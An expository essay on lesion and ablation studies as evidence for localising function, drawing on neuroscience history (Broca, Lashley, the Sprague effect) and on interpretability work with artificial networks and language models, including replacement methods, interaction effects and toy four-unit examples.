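# Lesion analysis and the localisation of function in neural networks that do not divide into units

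## What a lesion study does and what it is meant to show

A lesion study removes or disables part of a nervous system or artificial neural network and records what the system can no longer do. The investigator infers from the loss what the missing part did. Neurologists have reasoned about brain injuries in this way since the nineteenth century. Researchers now do much the same with artificial networks and call it ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws this parallel explicitly.

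The inference from a lesion to a function is most natural when each part of a system has its own function, as most parts of a car do. Training does not guarantee that the parts of a network will be like this, and in some networks they seem not to be.

### Units, layers and damage

An artificial neural network consists of many small calculating elements, its units, also known as artificial neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f. For inputs x₁ to xₙ its output is

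a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and this number a is the unit's activity. In the simplest networks the units stand in layers. The first layer receives the input, for instance the pixels of a picture. Each later layer receives the activities of the layer before it, and the activities of the last layer are the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the answers are mostly right. Nobody assigns a role to any unit along the way, which is why it takes an experiment to find out whether a unit has one. Some studies choose a larger element as their unit. In work on language models it may be an attention head, a component that carries information from one word of a text to another, or a whole block of layers.

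An experimenter lesions a connection by setting its weight to zero, and lesions a unit by zeroing all of its outgoing connections, so that the rest of the network receives nothing from it. Holding the unit's activity at zero has the same effect, though some experimenters hold it at another value, such as its average. Groups of units can be lesioned in the same way. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) zeroed the weights into or out of every unit in a group and measured the group's importance by how much the network's accuracy dropped on its test set.

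A little notation covers all of these cases. Let v(S) be the network's performance on some task when only the units in the set S are intact. The damage from lesioning a set of units L is then

D(L) = v(all units) − v(all units except L).

If a network classifies 95% of its test pictures correctly when whole and 80% without L, then D(L) is 15 percentage points.

### Single and double dissociation

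A drop in performance is weak evidence about function when it stands alone, since the loss of almost any busy part will cost something. Investigators therefore compare tasks. Suppose a network can name both animals and tools, and an experimenter lesions two different groups of units in turn (the figures are invented):

| | Task A: naming animals | Task B: naming tools |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95% | 95% |
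| Lesion 1 | 50% | 94% |
| Lesion 2 | 93% | 48% |

Lesion 1 harms animal naming (task A) and spares tool naming (task B), which is a single dissociation. This could mean that the first group of units serves animal naming, or that animal naming is the more fragile task and the first to suffer from damage anywhere. Lesion 2 counts against the second explanation, because it spares animal naming and severely impairs tool naming. Together, the two lesions form a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. In the textbook human example, some patients understand language but can hardly produce it, while others produce it but hardly understand it.

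*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* sets out the picture of the mind behind this reasoning, in which discrete components are connected by pathways, each component has its own function, and an injury sometimes damages one component and spares the rest. If this picture is right, a double dissociation is very good evidence. *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* calls the double dissociation the "gold standard" of the field, but argues from models of the brain's orienting systems that neither single nor double dissociations yield reliable conclusions.

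*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) reports a real case similar to the example of animals and tools. Guest and colleagues rebuilt a published model that names animals and artefacts, and damaged it at random. In one version, severing connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights hurt animal naming more than artefact naming. When they then trained the network on the items from an earlier study with the same model, severing connections hurt artefact naming more. They traced these differences to the statistics of the training items, such as how many features the items in each category had and how often those features occurred together. So random damage can produce a single dissociation, which may then reveal more about the training items than about where anything is located in the network.

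### Three things that "localised" can mean

Someone who localises a function in a part may be claiming that the part is necessary for the function. A large D(L) supports this directly, at least for the network as it stands and the task as tested. Or they may be claiming that the part is sufficient for the function. To test this, the investigator lesions everything except the part and measures how much of the function remains. The most ambitious claim is that the part performs a particular computation, such as detecting edges in a picture or carrying the one in an addition.

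A part can be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it. If a network holds two complete copies of a mechanism, either copy is enough, so the network can lose one without losing the function. A part can also be necessary without computing anything, as a power cable is for every program a computer runs.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a less trivial case, in which researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the microprocessor inside the Apple II and the Commodore 64. They removed transistors and found some whose loss stopped one video game from running but not another. In a brain, this would look like the discovery of a "Donkey Kong neuron". But engineers know the chip's design completely, and those transistors carry out generic operations that one game uses and the other does not. The lesion result correctly showed that Donkey Kong needed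 the transistors, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they compute something about Donkey Kong.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) separate these questions using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. One can ask what a cash register does (it adds), what steps it follows (it adds decimal digits, starting with the least significant, and carries), and what hardware it uses (gears or silicon). Lesions act on the hardware. Somebody who breaks the gears one by one learns which gears the machine needs, but must already have some idea of decimal addition to make much sense of the pattern of wrong totals.

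### From Broca's patient to artificial networks

In April 1861 a dying man named Leborgne came under the care of Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital. Leborgne had lost his speech twenty-one years before and answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan", but he still understood almost everything people said to him. When Broca asked how long he had been at the hospital, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger. Broca reasoned about the function before its place in the brain. Using the logic of a single dissociation, he argued that speech was separate from other faculties because it was "a faculty that can perish alone".

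Broca was more careful about the location of speech than his reputation suggests. Before describing the autopsy of a patient who had lost his speech, he set out what a series of such cases would show. If the damage appeared in different convolutions (folds of the brain's surface) with no pattern, articulate speech would have no seat. If it always appeared in the same convolution, that convolution would be the seat. If it stayed within one lobe but varied among that lobe's convolutions, the brain would localise its faculties only by region.

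Leborgne's autopsy found a cavity as large as a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, with the worst destruction in the third frontal convolution. Loss of speech had been his only symptom for ten years before his right side became paralysed. Broca inferred that the disease had begun in the frontal lobe and later spread to deeper structures that control movement. He called it "extremely probable" that speech was localised in the frontal lobes, but only possible that it was localised in a particular convolution. Some patients had kept talking despite deep frontal injuries, which seemed to count against this view. Broca's colleague Auburtin replied that those injuries must have missed the part needed for speech. The reply is logically fair, but it made the doctrine rather hard to refute.

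Broca's caution was justified. He had preserved the brains of Leborgne and a second patient, Lelong, without slicing them, and in 2007 *Paul Broca's historic cases*, by Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues, presented magnetic resonance scans of both. In each brain the damage ran much deeper than Broca could see, into a long tract of fibres that connects the front and back of the hemisphere. Lesions confined to what is now called Broca's area disrupt speech temporarily but do not cause severe, lasting speech loss. Damage from strokes and disease does not follow the boundaries an investigator would like to draw, so the region credited with a function may be only the most visible part of what was damaged.

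The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed chosen portions of their cortex, and tested what they remembered. His *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) reports that small lesions produced no symptoms or only brief ones. In some of the experiments, the degree of amnesia was proportional to the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, independent of its location. Lashley thought that either the cells that held the habit were scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or no cells had specialised in it at all. Damage of this kind cannot show which explanation is right, and the same ambiguity arises whenever a lesion in an artificial network causes a little harm everywhere.

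The site of a lesion mattered even in Lashley's own data. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, re-examined the records of a 1929 maze experiment in which Lashley had reported that serious loss of the habit was rare when less than 15% of the cortex was removed. Thomas sorted the rats by the site of the lesion as well as its size. Five rats with lesions of about 10 to 11%, all toward the back of the cortex in the parietal and occipital regions, made significantly more errors after surgery. Among rats with slightly larger lesions, of 12 to 15%, those with parietal damage got worse, while those with little or no parieto-occipital damage showed no significant change. That last group had only four animals, too few for the absence of an effect to mean much. Very small parieto-occipital lesions, under 5%, did no measurable harm, so the amount of tissue mattered as well. These results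 suggest that memory loss depended on the amount of cortex removed more than a strict localiser would expect, but less exclusively than Lashley believed. Lashley never denied localisation altogether. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded in 1950 that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex.

Lashley's result soon had a counterpart in machines. Rosenblatt (1958) presented the perceptron, an early artificial network that learned from examples, and argued that any one association might draw on a large proportion of its cells. Removing some cells would then have no appreciable effect on any single discrimination, but would begin to show up as "a general deficit in all learned associations". Later psychologists deliberately damaged networks to imitate patients. Guest and colleagues describe an influential case in which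 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) trained a network to read and then severed connections, removed units or added noise to the units' activity. The damaged network made errors like those of people with acquired dyslexia. Experimenters usually choose what to damage at random in such simulations, so they have to repeat each lesion many times and average the results.

In that work the network stood in for a brain. More recent studies lesion networks to understand the networks themselves, which are easier to lesion and observe than living brains. Lesioning a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, but in an artificial network it takes one line of code. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out that the experimenter can also record exactly how every other neuron responds. Restoring the saved weights undoes the damage completely, so the next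 lesion starts from the same intact network, with no healing, relearning or ageing in between. Using this precision, the experiments in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a dissociation between single units, some of which mattered for classification as a whole and others only for one class of input.

However, the difficulty Lashley met remains even when lesions are precise. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial system of 24 components whose roles its builders fixed in advance. Some components form redundant pairs, in which losing either member does little but losing both removes the function. Others form complementary pairs, which contribute only while both members are active. An investigator who lesioned the components one at a time would conclude that the redundant ones do almost nothing, and would credit each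 member of a complementary pair with the pair's whole contribution.

Something similar happens without such a design. Damage to one side of a brain often has little effect where damage to both sides is catastrophic, and Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, found the same difference in an artificial network with distributed representations. The builders of the 24 components could look up the right answer, but there is none to look up for a network that organised itself in training. Its work may be spread over hundreds of units that each take part in many tasks. What can we learn by damaging such a network if no unit has a job of its own?

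## The argument from damage to function, premise by premise

An investigator needs four premises to get from "the network fails without this part" to "this part did what the network now fails to do".

1. The thing removed is a working part of the network.
2. Removing it takes away its contribution and leaves the rest of the network working as before.
3. The size of the loss does not depend on which other parts are intact.
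4. What the network can no longer do is what the part did.

If the lesioned set L is a working part, the investigator can attribute the result to that part. Otherwise D(L) is still accurate for L, but L may be an arbitrary collection of elements, like the tissue that disease happened to destroy in Leborgne's brain. This is easy to overlook in artificial networks because the program that runs the network already lists its units, but that list only shows which elements are easy to lesion. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that many kinds of intervention fit one scheme if the basic elements are subspaces, that is, sets of directions in the space of a layer's activity. A single neuron is then one direction among many.

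If the rest of the network works as before, the whole difference between the intact and the lesioned network is due to the missing part, and D(L) measures its contribution. If the loss is also the same whatever else is intact, that contribution is a fixed quantity. In the notation for performance,

v(S together with L) − v(S) = D(L)

for every set S of the other units, and the damages from separate lesions simply add up. An investigator could then lesion a thousand units one at a time and know what any combination of them contributes. This can fail even where the rest of the network carries on exactly as before. In a network with two copies of a mechanism, losing one costs nothing while the other is intact and everything once it has gone.

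The final premise lets the investigator move from a measured deficit, such as "tool naming drops by 47 points without these units", to a description of function, such as "these units name tools". Most people who perform lesions want to make this inference, but a measurement of damage, however exact, cannot justify it alone.

### Does the rest work as before?

Neuropsychologists generally assume that the undamaged components of a mind keep working as they did before the injury. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the "locality" assumption and argued that it is probably not correct in general. She traced it to the view that the mind consists of modules that each work from their own inputs and cannot use information held in the others. If so, losing one module should not change how the others work. Farah proposed instead that human information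 processing is graded, distributed and interactive.

She tested the two views on three impairments: loss of knowledge about living things in particular, trouble disengaging visual attention, and inability to recognise faces overtly. In each case she compared the conclusions reached with and without the locality assumption, and judged those reached without it more plausible. For example, an investigator who assumes locality will explain a patient's loss of knowledge about living things by positing a component that holds that knowledge. Without the assumption, the injury may have removed something else that this knowledge depended on more than other knowledge did.

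*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary published alongside Farah's article, accepted that locality was doubtful and added that many neuropsychologists already worked without it. But it objected to the further step of treating representations as distributed. I think the logic of this objection is right, and it is easy to check on a small circuit.

Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, describes such a circuit, a simulation of four neurons with one simple role each. An input neuron excites two output neurons and an interneuron, and the interneuron inhibits the first output. Removing the interneuron therefore makes the first output more active. In a second version, the first output also inhibits the input neuron. Removing the interneuron again makes the first output more active, but the first output then suppresses the input neuron that excites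 it. Its activity falls, the input neuron recovers, and the cycle repeats. The second output oscillates too, although the interneuron was never connected to it. Neurologists call this spread of a lesion's effects diaschisis. In another version, the interneuron inhibits both outputs and the second output inhibits the first. Removing the interneuron ends its inhibition of the first output but increases the inhibition from the second. If these effects cancel, an investigator who watches only the first output will conclude that the interneuron does nothing. No function in this circuit is distributed across neurons, so interaction between neurons is enough by itself to break locality.

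Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how Farah's own computational models violated the assumption. Whether an artificial network violates it depends on what "working as before" means. A lesion elsewhere in the network leaves a unit's weights, bias and function f unchanged, so in that sense every artificial network satisfies locality. But the unit's inputs change, and its activity changes with them. Some of this change is harmless to the inference, since a missing contribution has to show up somewhere downstream. The inference becomes less reliable when the remaining units receive combinations of inputs that never occur in the intact network. Training shaped their responses only to the usual combinations, so a bad result may reflect the unusual inputs more than the loss of the part.

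### What to put in the missing part's place

An experimenter who lesions an artificial network must choose a value to replace the removed unit's activity, a choice that a surgeon removing brain tissue does not make. Zero is the obvious candidate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit's activity always lies between 8 and 12, with an average of 10, and that the next unit has a bias of −10 to cancel that average. Setting the first unit to zero leaves the second about 10 too low on every input, and may silence it. The damage could be enormous even if the variation between 8 and 12 carried no useful information.

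Setting the unit to its average of 10 avoids this. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models trained to reason, separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. A zero lesion removes both, while a mean lesion removes only the deviation, so the two measure different kinds of importance. The study still used zeros, because the mean lesions it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats its main experiments with means as a check.

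Using the mean also has a weakness, because a unit whose activity is nearly always either 0 or 10 can have a mean of 5, a value it hardly ever takes. Resampling avoids this by giving the unit the activity it has on another, randomly chosen input. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), resampling became common through causal scrubbing, a way of testing a hypothesis about a network's mechanism. The experimenter swaps in activity from inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether performance is maintained.

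A resampled value is realistic, but it comes from a different input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use this point to distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information about the current input, which is the effect a lesion study is meant to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then respond as they would to a different input, or receive a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training.

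Their remedy is to hold the component at whichever constant does the least harm. If ℓ measures how far the lesioned network's predictions depart from those of the intact network, the constant is

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of ℓ(network with the component held at a, intact network)

over the inputs of the task. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can beat the best constant. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random for each input, and an average over constants cannot be lower than the lowest of them. All these methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the optimal figure to spoofing. There is no formula for a\*, and they find it by gradual adjustment, much as training finds a network's weights.

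They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The components were attention heads and the blocks of ordinary units between the attention layers. As a further standard, they used counterfactual replacement, which gives a component the activity it has on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context consistent, but researchers have to devise suitable sentence pairs for each task.

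| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from a zero lesion was spoofing. Resampling did worse than mean replacement on this measure, presumably because a specific wrong name distorts the later layers' computation more than an average does. The correlations matter more for localisation, because a method that exaggerated every component's importance by the same factor would still rank them correctly. Zero lesions produced a ranking only loosely related to the counterfactual one.

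The choice of replacement also affects claims of sufficiency, because how much of a task a small circuit seems to explain depends heavily on what the rest of the network is made to output. Li and Janson searched for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform the task with everything else lesioned. With 1,000 connections intact, the best circuits under optimal replacement had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than under mean replacement and 88% lower than under resampling.

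The method of intervention also affects how local a function appears. In causal tracing, an experimenter obscures the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the original activity of a few layers, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson did this with the larger GPT-2-XL, restoring five attention layers at a time at the sentence's last word. When they obscured the subject with random noise, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% and the middle groups only 1.7%. Lashley's rat experiments did not settle whether memory was stored everywhere just because damage anywhere did a little harm. In this model, at least, some of the apparent spread came from the method of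 intervention.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal replacement cannot remove spoofing altogether, since every available constant may convey some information. The constants also depend on the task, though not on the particular input, so when an experimenter fits many of them at once, they could supply some of the performance attributed to the circuit. Optimal replacement measures how well the network could do without the information the component carries. To find out what happens when the component outputs nothing, an experimenter would still set it to zero.

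Even realistic values can combine into an unrealistic whole. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose the normal activities of two units, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius r. One input produces the point (r, 0), measured from the centre, and another produces (0, r). An experimenter who takes the first unit's activity from the first input and the second unit's from the second gets (r, r). Each number is normal, but the point lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. Enough such exchanges will produce an unrealistic point for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units' axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention in real models all pushed activity away from its natural distribution.

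They do not conclude that such experiments are worthless, because some stray changes are harmless. If the next layer multiplies activity h by weights W, a change u with Wu = 0 has no effect, since W(h + u) = Wh. Other changes can activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, and these may even produce the behaviour the investigator predicted, but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) says that how often this happens is disputed. It provides cases in which the harmful interventions are known and scores methods of detecting them.

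### From the loss to the function

Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, used "locality" for a different idea, that the function of a lesioned structure more or less equals the defects the damaged brain shows. This is the step from loss to function, and an investigator can get it wrong even when the lesion is clean.

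The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the mistake with a radio. Removing a part such as a resistor may make the radio howl, but, as Gregory explained in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, it does not follow that the part was "a suppressor for howling". The radio is now a different system, and its remaining parts work differently because their surroundings have changed. Similarly, removing the interneuron from Parker's circuit makes the circuit oscillate, although the interneuron's role was to inhibit one output. The oscillation comes from the loop that remains, so one has to know about the loop to describe the interneuron correctly.

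Gregory accepted that removing a part can reveal its function. In *The Logic of the Localization of Function in the Central Nervous System* (1962), he notes that children soon learn what their eyes are for by shutting them. The heart's function is harder to discover, and Aristotle thought the brain's job was to cool the blood. Shutting one's eyes is informative partly because it takes away sight and leaves the rest of the body working much as before.

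Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the inference from damage to function to the MOS 6502, the chip with the supposed "Donkey Kong neuron". They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if the system never drew its first frame.

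| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game are the candidates for a "Donkey Kong transistor" or a "Space Invaders transistor". (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) But Jonas and Kording call such labels "grossly misleading", since the transistors carry out generic operations such as parts of an addition. A fourth game might well need the same operation, and the transistor would then no longer seem specific to one game.

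The 1,565 harmless lesions also need careful interpretation, because "no effect" means only that a particular lesion did not change a particular measure. A transistor that the game uses only after the first frame would show no effect, and so would one that start-up needs only in the "on" position.

Jonas and Kording blame much of the difficulty on the behaviours they tested. Starting a game involves a great many operations, so it is hard to tell from a failed start which one went wrong. The lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetical operation, or had controlled exactly which instructions it was executing. Suspecting beforehand that the chip contained adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for them.

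Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading". He says that brains have far more redundancy than chips, and that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador thinks the lesion experiment illustrates the field's central problem, which is that researchers can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

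Sejnowski's point about software has some force for artificial networks. The chip was not designed for Donkey Kong in particular, so none of its transistors could have been specialised for the game. Training, however, builds a task into a network's weights, so a unit could serve only one task. The microprocessor therefore gives no reason to expect such units to be rare in networks. It does show that a selective loss can occur without one, so the loss alone does not establish that a specialised unit exists.

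Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a chip, because they resemble brains more closely and experimenters can observe and disturb every unit. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay counts as an advantage, since researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it. Lindsay recommends using an analysis to form a hypothesis about the mechanism, then testing it with a new experiment. For a lesion study, this would mean treating the claim that certain units are responsible for naming tools as a prediction about further interventions.

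### Necessary, sufficient and the conditions in between

Neuroscientists often summarise such experiments by calling a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. The neurons are called necessary if silencing them stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating or restoring them produces it. Grace Lindsay criticises this habit in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*. In logic, a sufficient condition needs no help from anything else, as being a bachelor is enough to make someone unmarried. But when researchers call a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, they do not mean that the structure could produce them without lungs.

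Lindsay's larger point, beyond the trivial one about lungs, is that any complex behaviour requires many circumstances together, including states of other circuits that the experimenter usually cannot observe. The same stimulation may have a different effect when chemical signals have changed those states. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups can therefore disagree about whether a structure is sufficient, and both can be right about their own experiment.

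One of Parker's diagrams shows how activation misleads. A neuron excites three others, and the output responds only when all four drive it together. Activating the first neuron produces the output and silencing it abolishes the output, so it passes both of the usual tests. Yet it could never drive the output alone. Lesioning the other three would reveal this, which is easy to do in an artificial network. But the experimenter must still define "alone" by deciding what the lesioned units output. Li and Janson's circuits performed very differently depending on that decision.

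Lindsay wants neuroscientists to keep perturbing brains, but to use the results to build a model that reproduces how the system generates a behaviour and how interventions change it. A lesion then tests the model, which must predict the effects of the damage along with everything else. She also mentions a proposal by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara to replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", which are closer to what an experimenter observes.

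Whether a neuron is indispensable still depends on the rest of the network. In Parker's simplest diagram, a neuron is indispensable while it is the only one that can drive an output. Once a second neuron can take over, the first is no longer indispensable, although its own role has not changed.

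## What it means for a network to be irreducible to its units

In some networks, a unit's importance does not depend on the other units, so a single lesion is enough to measure its contribution. The performance function v gives an exact way to tell these networks from others.

### When performance is a sum

The function v gives a score for every set of intact units, from the whole network down to the empty set, ∅. A network of n units has 2ⁿ such sets, or 16 for four units and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. A complete table of v would show how every possible lesion affects the score, but nobody could compile one for a network of realistic size.

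In the simplest case each unit i adds a fixed amount cᵢ to performance, whatever else is intact:

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of cᵢ over all units i in S.

A network's performance is a sum of fixed contributions from its units if and only if the loss from lesioning a unit does not depend on which other units are intact. If performance is such a sum, lesioning unit i removes one term, so the loss is cᵢ whichever other units are missing. Conversely, if losing a given unit always lowers performance by the same amount, one can rebuild the network from nothing, one unit at a time, and each unit will add its fixed amount.

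The interaction between two parts A and B measures how far they depart from it:

interaction = D(A and B together) − D(A) − D(B).

A network is irreducible to its units, in the sense that matters most for lesions, if its performance after every lesion cannot be calculated by adding up fixed contributions cᵢ from the units left intact. One test is to lesion two parts together and subtract the sum of the performance losses from lesioning each part alone from the joint loss. In an additive network the difference is always zero. It is positive when the two parts back each other up, and negative when they work only together, because losing one already removes whatever the other could have added.

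### Five networks of four units

Five invented networks each have four units, a, b, c and d. All five score 1 when whole and 0 when all four units are removed. One network is additive, with each unit contributing a quarter of the performance. The other four either work or fail, and they differ in what they need in order to work.

| What the network needs | Damage from losing one unit | Damage from losing two | Damage from losing three | Sum of the four single damages |
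|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular: each unit adds 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All four units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (a and b) or (c and d) | 0 | 0 for a with b, or c with d; 1 for the other four pairs | 1 | 0 |
| Any three of the four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two of the four | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lesioning one unit at a time gives the right answer for the additive network but is misleading in two opposite ways for the others. In the all-four network, every unit looks essential. If four laboratories each lesioned a different unit, each could claim to have found the seat of the function. Each would be right that its unit was necessary, but the losses they measured would add up to four times the performance the network could lose.

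Judged by single lesions, no unit in the last three networks seems to matter. The results are the same for all three, and would be the same for four idle units in a network that did its work elsewhere. Lesioning pairs begins to distinguish the networks, but in the any-two network all ten single and pair lesions are harmless and every pairwise interaction is zero. An investigator who stopped at pairs would have good evidence that the four units were idle, even though lesioning a third unit would stop the network.

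The order of the lesions also affects which unit looks responsible. Removing a from the any-three network has no visible effect, but then removing b makes the network fail, so b looks responsible. If the order were reversed, a would look responsible.

Even the interaction between two units can change with the context. In the third network, where either pair (a and b, or c and d) is enough, a and b have an interaction of zero as long as c and d are intact. Once c is gone, losing either a or b lowers performance by 1, and so does losing both, so the interaction is −1. Neither a nor c can do the other's job, yet their interaction in the intact network is +1, which would normally suggest that one can. Instead, the pairs back each other up. These pairs are the network's conjunction sets, the smallest sets of units that suffice on their own.

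A quick check can show that a network is not additive. In an additive network, the damages from removing each unit alone must add up to the damage from removing all of them, which is 1 in all five examples. The last column of the table shows that four of the five fail this check. A network can pass it and still not be additive. Suppose a network needs a together with either b or c. Removing only a does damage of 1, and removing only b or only c does none, so the damages add up to 1 and a seems to be solely responsible for the network's performance, even though a alone scores 0.

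Three of the five networks can be almost the same machine. Let each of the four units send a 1 to an output unit, which adds up what it receives, adds its bias, and fires if the result is above zero. With a bias of −3.5 the output fires only if all four units are intact. With −2.5 any three will do, and with −1.5 any two. The four units do exactly the same thing in each case, but the damage from losing one drops from 1 to 0 because of a single number in a fifth unit that nobody lesioned. Damage measures how much depends on a unit, which is partly a fact about its neighbours. (A unit's average effect over every order in which one could add the four, its Shapley value, is 0.25 in all five networks.)

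Ay (2020), in *Ingredients for robustness*, treats such cases in general. The theory assigns a term to every set of inputs that work together, and a lesion deletes every term that involves a lost input. In one example a unit has six inputs and three terms, one for inputs 1, 2 and 3, one for 3 and 4, and one for 5 and 6. Losing input 3 deletes two of the terms and leaves only the last. An investigator who could perform every possible lesion could recover all the terms by a procedure called Möbius inversion, which alternately adds and subtracts the results for smaller and smaller sets. Ay applies it to the logarithms of probabilities, but it works equally well for v. For two units it gives

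m(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅),

which is whatever the pair achieves beyond the separate effects of its members. The additive network has only single-unit terms, of 0.25 each, and the all-four network has one term, of 1, for the full set. The any-two network has a term of 1 for each of its six pairs, −2 for each of its four triples and 3 for the full set (6 − 8 + 3 = 1). The rule "any two will do" is simple to state, but written as a sum it needs eleven corrections to one another.

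In Ay's six-input example, three well-chosen lesions are enough to recover the three terms. But choosing those lesions requires knowing where the interactions are, and without that knowledge one may need every possible lesion. Ay also notes that losing a unit that takes part in an interaction may still change nothing, because the system compensates. Lesions therefore reveal least about the mechanisms of the systems that withstand damage best.

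### When a second lesion repairs the first

In all of these networks, further damage never improves performance. But a network of two units can work when both are intact or both are gone, and fail when only one remains. Removing either unit alone lowers performance by 1, removing both lowers it by 0, and the interaction is −2. This happens, for example, when one unit pushes the output to the left, the other pushes it equally hard to the right, and the task requires the output to stay in the middle.

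If extra damage never helped, losing both units would do at least as much harm as the worse of the two single lesions. The interaction could then not fall below the negative of the smaller single-lesion harm, which here gives a limit of −1. A lower value, such as −2, means that one lesion has undone some of the harm of the other.

Extensive damage to the visual cortex on one side leaves a cat blind in the opposite half of its visual field, a condition called hemianopia. In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second injury could restore some of the lost vision. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, he either removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the cortical damage or cut the fibres connecting the two colliculi. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head toward visual targets. The cats partly regained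 the ability to detect stimuli in the blind half, a recovery now known as the Sprague effect.

Lomber and Payne (1996), in *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, came closer to the two-unit network by temporarily silencing matching regions on the two sides of the brain with cooling. Cooling one superior colliculus, or a region of visual cortex on one side, made cats neglect the opposite half of the visual field. When they also cooled the matching region on the other side, most of the deficit disappeared.

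Lomber and Payne concluded that these regions are essential for normal detection and orienting, and that one-sided neglect results from an imbalance between the hemispheres. The second conclusion considerably weakens the first. Each region is essential while its partner is working, because losing only one made the cats neglect half their visual world, but they managed fairly well without either.

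Not every second lesion has this effect. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* reports that in two cats that had lost all the adjoining visual areas of one hemisphere, cooling one region on the opposite side restored virtually normal orienting, while cooling either of two nearby regions did not.

The usual explanation is that each colliculus receives excitation from the cortex on its own side and inhibition from the other side of the brain. Without the excitation, the inhibition silences a physically undamaged colliculus. Dakos, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, reversed the blindness without any second lesion. They removed the left visual cortex of three cats and confirmed that the blindness was stable for at least two and a half months. Then they trained the cats daily with a flash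 and a sound from the same place in the blind half of the visual field. After seven weeks, all three responded to lights at every position tested and located single lights correctly on 89 to 95% of trials on either side. The visual cortex was still missing, but the deficit from losing it had fallen from nearly total to close to zero.

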